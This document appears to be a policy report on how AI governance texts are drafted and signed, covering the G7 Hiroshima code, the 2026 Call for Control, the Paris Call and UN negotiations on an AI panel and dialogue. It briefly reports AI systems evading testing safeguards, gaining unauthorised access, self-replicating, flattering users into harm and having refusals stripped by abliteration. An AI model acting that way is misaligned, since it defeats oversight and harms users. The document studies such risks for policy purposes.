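At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 leaders started the Hiroshima Process, a series of talks on generative AI. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, they issued eleven guiding principles and a longer code of conduct that turns each principle into practical steps.

The leaders addressed both texts to organisations developing the most advanced AI systems, mostly companies. They asked developers to look for risks before and after release, watch for misuse, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose their risk management policies and protect their models from theft. The remaining principles cover labels for AI-generated content, safety research, work on problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

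The G7 code is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. It lists dangers that developers should test for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. In the same fortnight, negotiators at Bletchley replaced a passage about systems that seek influence with the phrase "unintended issues of control". All seven G7 members also signed the Bletchley text, so the same governments accepted blunter language in the smaller group.

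Group size may not be why the G7 code is more detailed than the Bletchley Declaration. The code lists what a company's engineers should check, and a government can put self-replication on a checklist without believing that it will happen. At Bletchley, governments were stating their own view of the danger. The G7 also called its code "voluntary guidance", so the detail committed its members to little.

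### Monitoring, red lines and the question of who is covered

Press reports in October 2023 contrasted the EU, which was finishing a binding AI Act, with the United States and Japan, which preferred a lighter approach. The European Commission published eleven draft principles for public comment in the middle of that month, and the leaders also issued eleven, so the list was probably close to settled by mid-October. Signs of disagreement are easier to find in the passages around the list.

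One of these concerns monitoring. The leaders committed to develop proposals for monitoring tools that would "help organizations stay accountable". They also encouraged companies to support monitoring mechanisms "which we may explore to develop". The first sentence is much firmer than the second, and the difference looks like a compromise in which each side kept its own wording. The EU had the most obvious interest in the firmer sentence, but we can't tell from the wording who wrote which.

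The code also contains something like a prohibition. Organisations "should not" develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, and the leaders described such conduct as "not acceptable". But nobody defined "substantial", and nobody is responsible for applying the rule. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, bans named practices such as social scoring and attaches fines. The G7 leaders also agreed that jurisdictions could take "their own unique approaches" to implementation, which allowed the EU to legislate and the US and Japan not to.

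The G7 also did not fully settle who its AI principles covered in October 2023. That December, it extended them, where relevant, to everyone who deploys or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle on responsible use.

Of these, the monitoring promise had the clearest result. In February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire on how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label content, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. About twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, including several leading American developers and several large Japanese firms. Companies that don't report face no penalty. Still, the seven governments' hedged promise led to a working procedure at the OECD, whereas negotiators deleted the monitoring clause from the Paris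 statement.

Japan then sought more supporters without reopening the text. In May 2024 it launched a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions that back the Hiroshima Process. This partly avoids the trade-off between strong text and wide support, because a small group writes the text and a larger one can then only accept it or stay out. Supporting the code commits most of these countries to little, since it is addressed to developers and they have few or no frontier developers.

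### The same seven members, two years later

The later G7 texts allow a cleaner test because the group stayed the same size. In June 2025, at Kananaskis in Canada, the leaders issued a statement on *AI for Prosperity*. Canada collected several short joint statements on separate subjects instead of attempting the usual long communiqué. This lowers the risk that a dispute over one subject will block agreement on the others. The AI statement is mostly about getting small businesses and public services to use AI and about its energy demand, whereas in 2023 the G7 concentrated on the risks developers should guard against.

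The G7 had the same members on both occasions, but their governments had changed, above all in the United States, where the Trump administration had replaced one that favoured voluntary safety commitments. When every member must agree, the most reluctant one limits how strong the text can be, whatever the group's size. A smaller group gets a stronger text if it leaves out the reluctant state, but the G7 can't leave out the United States.

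The 2026 summit took place in Evian, France. AI executives warned the leaders there about frontier models, judging by Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*, a trade-press report that appears to describe this summit. It reports that the United States openly opposed multilateral agreements that could undermine its industrial advantage, while the EU and Canada were moving to reduce their ties to American technology companies. November's Paris declaration cites the "Hiroshima process" and the "Frontier Safety Commitments" from Seoul as work it builds on, but for Evian it cites only an "AI meeting". That may mean Evian produced little text worth reusing.

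### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, instead wrote an appeal and invited other leaders to join. The full text, about 240 words, is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September.

The Call is much firmer in tone than any of the AI summit texts. The Bletchley negotiators had changed "must be designed" to "should be designed", but the Call uses "must" four times, including in the sentence "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." It does not use "voluntary" or "as appropriate". It also presents as fact what the Bletchley text had treated as a possibility: "Recently we have seen capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards". It then mentions systems that gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

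They make three requests, each to a different audience:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
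- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The request for mandatory testing got the most attention, but the sentence asks companies to write protocols that include such testing, not governments to pass a law. A developer whose internal rules require a test before every release could reasonably say that it already complies, at least with that half of the sentence. The demand for access by outside evaluators is harder to meet with internal rules alone, although the word "sufficient" leaves room for argument.

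Under the third request, governments would commit to almost nothing, because they would only have to "explore" the institution. But that institution would have more authority than any body that governments proposed in the summit declarations. Verification in particular would let someone outside a country check what its companies are doing. The leaders did not define the thresholds or name anyone to do so.

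The signatories themselves promise very little, because the main verb is "call for". Most of the companies that would have to test their models are American or Chinese, and neither government signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were also absent. Governments can agree much more easily on strict rules for firms based in other countries. However, Germany and Canada did sign, and both have AI developers of some importance, so the rules could also apply to some signatories' own firms.

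The number of countries supporting the Call grew after its launch. The launch list has 22 names, which is probably why 22 is sometimes given as the number of countries. Two of those names are Finland's president and prime minister, and another is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries, the number in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The Dutch government's version a day later had 21, and by 25 September Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26. Von der Leyen's name does not mean that all EU governments support the Call, since neither France nor Italy was on the launch list.

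Leaders signed the Call by name and office, and their offices differ. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates are represented by their foreign ministers, and Latvia by its president, whose executive powers are limited. Knowing which politician signed can help readers judge whether a country's government will act on the Call.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, about seven weeks after the Call for Control, Macron brought together some 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. They produced a declaration that companies signed alongside governments. Governments published it under different titles: the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

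When France hosted the February 2025 summit, Macron's envoy called catastrophic risks "science fiction", and the 57 countries that signed the statement merely noted the safety commitments from Seoul. The French text of November 2026 names loss of control and model misalignment as risks to measure and mitigate, and treats the Seoul commitments as groundwork. The group was far smaller the second time, which fits the idea that fewer signatories permit stronger wording. But France had evidently changed its mind as well, and the incidents described in the Call for Control had made the subject harder to dismiss, so the comparison can't separate the effect of group size from these other causes.

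Signatories use "commit" or "are committed" for nine separate promises. How much each promise is worth depends on what follows the verb.

| Subject | Who promises | Wording | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | all signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | applies to standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | developers | "commit to disclose" | none stated |
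| Outside evaluation | developers | commit to "support" it | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown mechanisms | developers | "commit to implement" | operations "within their control" |
| Liability for large-scale damage | policymakers | "recognize the need" for clear legal frameworks | weak verb |
| Incident reporting | all signatories | "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" | weak verb |
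| Whistleblower channels | policymakers | "commit to offer" | concerns raised "on reasonable grounds" |

The declaration's toughest-sounding promise is "strict compliance" with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". If a country's authorities have neither set nor recognised any standards, companies there have nothing to comply with. The promise matters in countries that already regulate, but the law there requires compliance anyway.

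The promise of "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" in that same sentence is unconditional. Two paragraphs later, developers make their own commitment to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The word "appropriate" appears nowhere else in the declaration. The repetition looks like separate insertions that nobody merged, perhaps from different companies, though no draft that could confirm this is public.

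"Proportionate to the risk" is a sensible condition, because it directs scarce outside evaluators to the models that matter instead of every minor release. But the developer alone judges what is proportionate. "Consistent with existing practices" weakens the commitment further, because a company that already admits evaluators on its own terms can carry on as before. Lawyers usually let a specific clause prevail over a general one, and although no court will interpret this text, a company under criticism will quote the specific clause.

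Other passages are worded with similar care. Developers "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate" continuous risk management and rigorous internal testing, where "recognize the importance" weakens "must mandate". They acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for stripping out a model's trained refusals by editing its internal parameters, but also stress the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The signatories include Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, which all publish or distribute such models. Developers promise to build shutdown mechanisms only for operations within their control, which excludes copies that other people run.

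Governments hedged too on incident reporting, where signatories recognise the value "of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". In September, the leaders behind the Call for Control had asked UN members to explore creating an institution. The November text refers to a mechanism instead, and leaves open whether it would help at all. Five governments on the September launch list (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) accepted this weaker version seven weeks later.

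Some promises are precise enough for an outsider to check. Policymakers commit to provide secure, confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without retaliation, and anyone can find out whether a government has opened one. Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms "including during training and internal use", stages that most earlier declarations did not mention. Their commitment to disclose known risks has no escape clause.

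*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA nevertheless said the text lacks teeth, and notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits. The criticism about limits is right. Ministers in Seoul agreed in 2024 to identify thresholds for severe risk, but the Paris Call does not use the word "threshold". It also sets no deadlines, even though the signatories speak of the urgency of "tangible and immediate results". As a general complaint about enforcement, "lacks teeth" would apply to every declaration on AI, and it understates the promises on whistleblowers and shutdown.

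Macron's summary was more generous than the text. He wrote on X that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities, the first being better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models. But the United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

### Who signed, and on which list

Published lists for the Paris Call disagree, and the differences do not follow the usual pattern of a list that grows over time.

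| Text | Date | Source | Countries | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 21 September | President of the Republic of Finland | 20 | European Commission |
| Call for Control | 22 September | Stanciuc | 21 | European Commission |
| Call for Control | 25 September | Perspektif | 26 | not counted here |
| Paris Call | 10 November, morning | Government of the Netherlands | 9 | 9 companies |
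| Paris Call | 10 November, evening | Stanciuc | 6 | 10 companies |

Both Paris lists include Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and dates all nine signatures to 9 November. It appeared several hours before the article that counts six countries, so late signatures don't explain the gap. The article may have relied on an earlier count. Both lists also name Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The article adds a tenth company, Tokyo's Sakana AI, but omits Japan, possibly because of a clerical mix-up.

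*Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a wire report in ABC Color, gives a third number, eight, but that is how many countries had representatives at the meeting. Attending and signing are separate matters, as the American case shows.

The discrepancy matters particularly for the United Kingdom, which had not signed the February 2025 statement in Paris or, at its launch, the Call for Control. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said in September he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. If the Dutch list is right, Britain joined a French text in the meantime. Anyone relying on the count of six would conclude that it had stayed out of all three.

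### Rival groups

Governments also use small groups to organise partners around a particular interest. In 2026 the United States led the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, and China promoted its World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. Neither is a good test of whether small groups write stronger safety language, because the main purpose of each is to decide who works with whom. They do show that Washington and Beijing are willing to write joint texts when they can choose the members and the subject.

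### Stronger on which measure?

Group size made no difference to legal obligation. The G7 code is voluntary, the Call for Control is an appeal, and the signatories of the Paris Call made political promises. The Chinese project could be an exception, since an international organisation normally rests on a founding agreement that binds its members, but the obligation would come from the kind of instrument, not the number of states.

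Small groups wrote more precise texts, with one important exception. The G7 code and the Paris Call both describe conduct in more detail than the Bletchley, Paris 2025 or New Delhi texts, but 27 countries in Seoul made a promise on thresholds that the nine or fewer in Paris did not repeat. All three small-group texts mention outside testing of models, and the way they word it shows how the audience affects the wording.

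| Text | Governments | Are developers signatories? | Wording on outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, 2023 | 7 and the EU | no | one of several methods that developers should use |
| Call for Control, 2026 | 20 to 26 and the European Commission | no | companies should adopt it, with sufficient access for evaluators |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 6 to 9 | yes | developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |

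The largest of the three groups made the firmest demand. The Paris Call has the weakest wording. It is also the only one of the three texts that AI companies signed, and those companies would have to admit the evaluators. Still, a cautious promise from OpenAI or Anthropic about its own models may well change more than a strict demand from 26 governments that do not regulate either company.

The G7 governments went furthest in delegating work in practice, because the OECD now runs a reporting system for their code. The leaders behind the Call for Control asked for much more delegation, but so far their request has not been met. The Paris Call's signatories recognise the role of the existing international network of government testing bodies and agree to create a public repository of evaluation material, but they don't name anyone to run it.

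## What happens to AI language in United Nations negotiations?

The leaders behind the Call for Control made their most ambitious request, for a new international institution for AI, to the members of the United Nations. By then, those governments had spent two and a half years negotiating AI texts and had struggled to agree on the powers of a scientific panel and an annual meeting. Outsiders can follow much of these negotiations because the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, publishes far more of its working papers than a summit host does.

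### How the Assembly writes a resolution

Most General Assembly resolutions only make recommendations to governments, so a resolution on AI has roughly the legal force of a summit declaration. But the Assembly can give instructions inside the UN. It can set up a body, appoint its members and tell the secretary-general to staff it.

Sometimes one government writes the text and recruits other states to co-sponsor it. For larger projects, the President of the Assembly appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, who draft the text as the host does at a summit. They write up delegations' views in an elements paper, then issue a first complete text, called the zero draft. Delegations go through it paragraph by paragraph, and the co-facilitators issue numbered revisions.

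According to the calendar in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*, delegations went through the zero draft of one AI resolution five times between 1 April and 12 May 2025, and read Rev 1 three times in May. By 17 July, there had been three more revisions. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), from the start of the process, opens with a warning that its contents are not necessarily proposed wording, so no delegation had to object to them yet.

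When a text looks stable, the co-facilitators can put it under a silence procedure. It then becomes a numbered official document, as does any amendment that a state proposes at that stage. The Assembly adopts most resolutions without a vote, but any delegation can demand a recorded vote, and the UN then publishes how each state voted. Delegations can explain their positions in the hall, and the UN's press office summarises these statements.

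### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, written by the United States, on 21 March 2024. It adopted a second, written by China, on 1 July. Each government co-sponsored the other's text, and neither text went to a vote.

| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | United States | China |
| Co-sponsors | more than 120 | more than 140 |
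| Title | "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development" | "Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence" |
| Main concern | how people should build and use AI | helping developing countries acquire AI skills, data and computing power |
| Most pointed phrase | "refrain from or cease" using certain AI systems | "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |

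Both resolutions leave out military AI. No numbered drafts of either appear to be public, so the final wording is the main evidence of what each side gave up.

In March, China accepted a passage calling on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". The passage is stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, which China had also signed, but each government decides for itself which of its systems it covers. In July, the United States accepted the phrase about a non-discriminatory business environment, which can easily be read as a complaint about American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Washington conceded little, since a recommendation does not change export law. In return, the Chinese text repeats the American formula "safe, secure and trustworthy", and the US mission later said it had worked to include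 such language.

The risk language in these texts is mild. Natorski quotes a 2024 UN resolution on AI for sustainable development in which misuse of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges", a phrase that hedges with both "could" and "potential".

The phrases then became agreed language. *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), from the London-based digital rights group Global Partners Digital, urged negotiators of the next big UN text, the Global Digital Compact, to treat resolution 78/265 as a precedent. The negotiators copied the resolution's list of the eleven stages of an AI system's life, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", and kept repeating "safe, secure and trustworthy". But by July 2024 their AI section still had no version of the resolution's passage on ceasing to use systems that violate human rights.

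### The Global Digital Compact, from zero draft to Rev 3

That text was the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on internet access, data and AI. The Assembly adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a long statement on reforming international cooperation. Sweden and Zambia co-facilitated the Compact. The table compares the zero draft of April 2024, which Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces, with the UN's *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July.

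| Subject | Zero draft | Rev 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | "the central role of the UN in supporting international AI governance" | "an important role to play in shaping, enabling and supporting such governance" |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | "commit to adhere to" it | "taking into account" frameworks such as this one |
| Scientific panel | reports every six months and early warnings "as necessary" | assessments, with no schedule |
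| Global Dialogue | an annual meeting of experts, including government AI safety institutes | a meeting of governments and others that "could be informed by" the panel |
| Money | a fund with a target of $100 million for 2025 | "innovative financing options" for the Assembly to consider |

Negotiators weakened the UNESCO clause the most. Governments had already adopted the recommendation at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, so in principle it was agreed language. But a promise to "adhere to" it would have made it closer to a duty, and over three months of talks negotiators reduced the promise to taking it into account.

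It is harder to tell who gained from the change in the UN's role. "Central" implies that the G7, the OECD and the AI summits should be secondary to the UN, so a government that prefers those venues would want the word removed. But as "central" came out, the UN's part also grew from "supporting" governance to "shaping" it, which implies some say over the content. This looks like a trade, though no published account confirms one. The wording on an "important role" remained in the adopted Compact. *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), published by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal political foundation, reports that China's foreign ministry nonetheless referred to the UN as the "main channel" for digital governance when it welcomed the Compact.

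Even the heading of the Global Digital Compact's AI section went through four versions. The zero draft read "Govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". Rev 1, which Digital Watch also reproduces, replaced "govern" with "strengthen international governance of". Rev 2 of 26 June (UN, *Global Digital Compact*, 2024) changed the verb to "enhance" and put AI ahead of other emerging technologies, and Rev 3 removed the other technologies. Enhancing the governance of a technology is a weaker commitment than governing it, because a government can claim to have enhanced governance by attending a meeting.

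The drafters also scaled back the follow-up. Under the zero draft, governments would have met every two years, starting in the Assembly's 80th session, to review progress and negotiate a "Progress Declaration." Rev 3 provided for one meeting, in the 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

### Broken silence

The public record is thinnest for the stage when states bargained hardest. On 12 July, the co-facilitators put Rev 3 of the Global Digital Compact under silence, meaning it would be treated as agreed unless a state objected by 3 p.m. New York time on 16 July, according to *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024) by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. States objected in time. In ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), issued three days later, a group of civil society organisations complained that Rev 3, unlike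 the earlier versions, was not public. The copy now in circulation is on a non-governmental organisation's website.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reported that more than ten states broke silence on the Compact before the summit, but did not name them. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), by the internet policy research foundation DNSRF, describes outsiders as "entirely blind" to what the disagreement was about. The best clue came from a government official, who wrote on a specialist mailing list that it was fair to assume silence had broken on "most issues of importance to us".

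An unofficial copy of Rev 4 surfaced on 28 August. DNSRF compared the internet passages and found that governments had rewritten the paragraph on cutting off internet access. Rev 3 required any restriction to respect "legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination", while Rev 4 required it to accord with national legislation and comply with international law. The new wording is weaker because a government writes its own legislation. The adopted text also softened the clause on AI financing by making the options "voluntary".

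### Russia's amendment to the Pact

Because the Compact was an annex, it would pass or fail with the Pact for the Future. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summit of the Future Highlights* (2024) mentions "a series of broken silence procedures" before the summit. The outcome was still so uncertain on the morning of 22 September that Guterres had three speeches ready, one for approval, one for rejection and one in case the result was unclear, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*.

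Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, then proposed an amendment with Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria. It would have added a paragraph against UN intervention in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. The wording comes from Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which every member has accepted, so a vote against it would have been awkward to explain at home. The UN (2024) also described the amendment as giving primacy to talks between governments, which would have played down the role of civil society and business.

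The Republic of the Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, moved that the Assembly take no action on Russia's amendment. This let governments block the amendment without voting on the Charter language it contained. The motion passed by 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Sudan and the amendment's six sponsors voted against it.

The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote. DW reported that Vershinin had threatened to leave the consensus if the amendment failed, and the Russian state agency TASS quoted him as distancing Russia from both the Pact and the Compact. He singled out disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations in the UN human rights office, neither of which has much to do with AI. Although a permanent member of the Security Council distanced itself from the Compact on the day it was adopted, the Compact still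 counts as a consensus text because nobody demanded a vote on the text itself.

### Who chooses the experts

The Compact promised a panel and a Dialogue but did not settle what either would do. Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the resolution that set out those details. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

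The hardest structural question was how to choose scientists whom governments would trust but not control. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reproduced the zero draft of 19 March paragraph by paragraph beside its own comments (ICC, 2025). Under that draft, the secretary-general would appoint a body of 20 experts to run the work, and the Assembly would elect a second body of 40 advisers, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups.

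By 15 May the co-facilitators had merged these into one panel of 40, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). A 20-member committee would choose the panel. The secretary-general would name half of the committee, and a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the Assembly, would elect the other half from candidates nominated by states. Three weeks later, the UN's Rev 2 (2025) removed both the committee and the plenary. Instead, the secretary-general would recommend a "closed list" of 40 people and the Assembly would appoint them. Later drafts dropped the word "closed" but kept the procedure.

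The remaining fight was over smaller clauses, and several moved back and forth:

| Clause | Rev 2, 4 June | Rev 3, 24 June | Rev 4, 17 July | Adopted, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing conflicts of interest | "encourages" | "requires" | "requires" | "requires" |
| Nominations by governments | "due consideration" | "due consideration" | not mentioned | "due consideration" |
| Limit of two members with the same | no limit | nationality | affiliation | nationality or affiliation |

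Rev 2 dropped the zero draft's requirement to disclose conflicts of interest. On 17 June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned of "serious concerns" about the negotiations, and a week later the UN's Rev 3 (2025) restored the requirement. The timing suggests that outside pressure helped, though delegations may have wanted the change anyway. Rev 3 also dropped a phrase covering "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, which narrowed what had to be disclosed.

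Governments recovered some influence at the end of the negotiations. The UN's Rev 4 (2025) dropped the clause on government nominations and replaced the nationality limit with a limit on affiliation. The adopted text restored both the clause and the nationality limit, which holds the United States and China to a combined four of the panel's 40 seats. According to the panel's first report, those two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

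### What the panel may study

The panel's mandate narrowed between the zero draft and the adopted version. Under the zero draft, the panel would have assessed AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" and identified "model biases". The adopted version omits capabilities and biases, and asks the panel to synthesise and analyse "existing research". The business lobby had asked for a clear statement that the panel would not do new research, and had questioned the meaning of "model biases". Both changes went the lobby's way, but this doesn't prove that it caused either one.

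The panel's main product is one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. That wording closely follows the phrase the UN's climate science panel uses for its own reports. In early 2024, the drafters of the Compact wanted early warnings and a report every six months. An annual cycle is slow for AI, because a report that goes to governments in July can be out of date by the autumn, but the panel may add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary".

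The exclusion of military AI became more explicit across revisions. In Rev 2, it appeared only in a remark about the Compact. In Rev 3, the resolution itself "does not touch" AI for military purposes. From Rev 4 onwards, the activities of the panel and the Dialogue are also "limited to the non-military domain". Because the Rev 3 wording restricted only the resolution, it might have let the panel discuss, for example, a cyber tool that armies also use. Governments deal with military AI in separate texts.

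Developing countries made gains elsewhere in the text. Rev 2 covered their main concern in only two words, "capacity gaps". In Rev 3 the co-facilitators added a clause on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills, taken almost word for word from the Compact, where it was already agreed language.

### A summary instead of a negotiated text

Delegations changed the planned result of the Dialogue in every draft:

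| Draft, 2025 | What the Dialogue would lead to |
|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | a summary by the two co-chairs |
| Rev 1, 15 May | a summary, and a declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Rev 2, 4 June | a summary, and a "substantive chapter" in the review of the Compact |
| Rev 3, 24 June | a summary, and a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Rev 4, 17 July | a summary, and a negotiated declaration that companies and others could endorse |
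| Adopted, 26 August | a summary, and "common understandings" reached through consultations |

Every government must accept every line of a declaration, but the two co-chairs can write a summary of what they heard without anyone's consent. A government that dislikes a sentence in the summary can say it never held that position. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the proposed resolution on AI governance was contentious, and calls the replacement of Rev 4's declaration with a co-chairs' summary the most significant late change.

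In the spring, the business lobby had argued for a non-binding outcome so that participants in the Dialogue could exchange good practice "instead of becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text". That is a reasonable point about how to use a two-day meeting. But without such negotiations, governments never have to reveal where they disagree, and the UN gets a record of themes rather than positions.

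The adopted clause still requires more than a summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. "Consultations" is softer than "negotiations", and "common understandings" does not commit governments to a titled document. But the clause retains the word "agree", so governments have postponed the argument over a joint text until 2027.

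The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said that the group's flexibility should not be mistaken for giving up its priorities. Denmark welcomed the consensus on behalf of the EU. The UN press summary records no American statement on the AI text, though the United States objected to another resolution that morning. It demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against.

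### The vote on forty names

Six months later, in February 2026, the United States did object when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members from the secretary-general's list. The UN's digital office and two UN agencies had narrowed more than 2,600 candidates to 40, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

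The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports a vote of 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote, and the count does not show whether they were absent or preferred not to take a side.

Ukraine abstained because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one name. It supported the panel and had joined a statement welcoming it, which Cyprus made for the EU and others. Without Ukraine's explanation, the abstention could be mistaken for partial agreement with Washington. Other supporters also had reservations. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement,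 and to publish those rules.

The vote may also help explain the wording of the New Delhi declaration, which the United States joined later that month. The Paris statement of 2025 had relied on the planned UN panel and Dialogue, and the United States did not join it. The New Delhi text mentions neither, as DFRLab pointed out. India may have had other reasons for this, but the United States would have found it very hard to sign an endorsement of the panel in the same month it voted against the panel's members.

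### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN counts delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure of more than 170. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI forum with all 193 member states at the table. All 193 were invited, but not all attended. The United States, which in February had called the Dialogue an overreach, sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and growth.

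The panel presented its preliminary report there. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The resolution's term "non-prescriptive" had already suggested that the panel would not recommend policies. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press two days later argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

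The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance produced a co-chairs' summary, which came out some time after the meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as the divide between rich and poor countries, capacity, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office (ODET), says that the co-chairs "observed four areas of emerging convergence". The words "observed" and "emerging" are careful choices, since no government had to confirm that its position was converging with others'.

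Tanner and colleagues report that the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions during the preparations. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Because only governments could change the text, their ranking helps explain the drafting of 2025, when the clause on capacity grew and "the development of safe, secure and trustworthy" AI stayed the same length.

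### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework, backed by independent oversight, for managing AI risks (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His second term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

The existing timetable offers two openings. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must seek the "common understandings" left over from 2025. The Compact's review follows in the Assembly's 82nd session, and Guterres's deadline falls about two months into that session. Governments can also decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Rev 2 had stated that the Assembly "shall" review both bodies, but under the adopted text it "may" consider their continuation. The Dialogue currently has a mandate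 for only one more meeting.

The current session's agenda item is limited to preparing for the review. Under Rev 3 of the Compact, the President of the Assembly appoints two co-facilitators during this session to negotiate the review's format.

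## Why do declarations on military AI lose either content or signatories?

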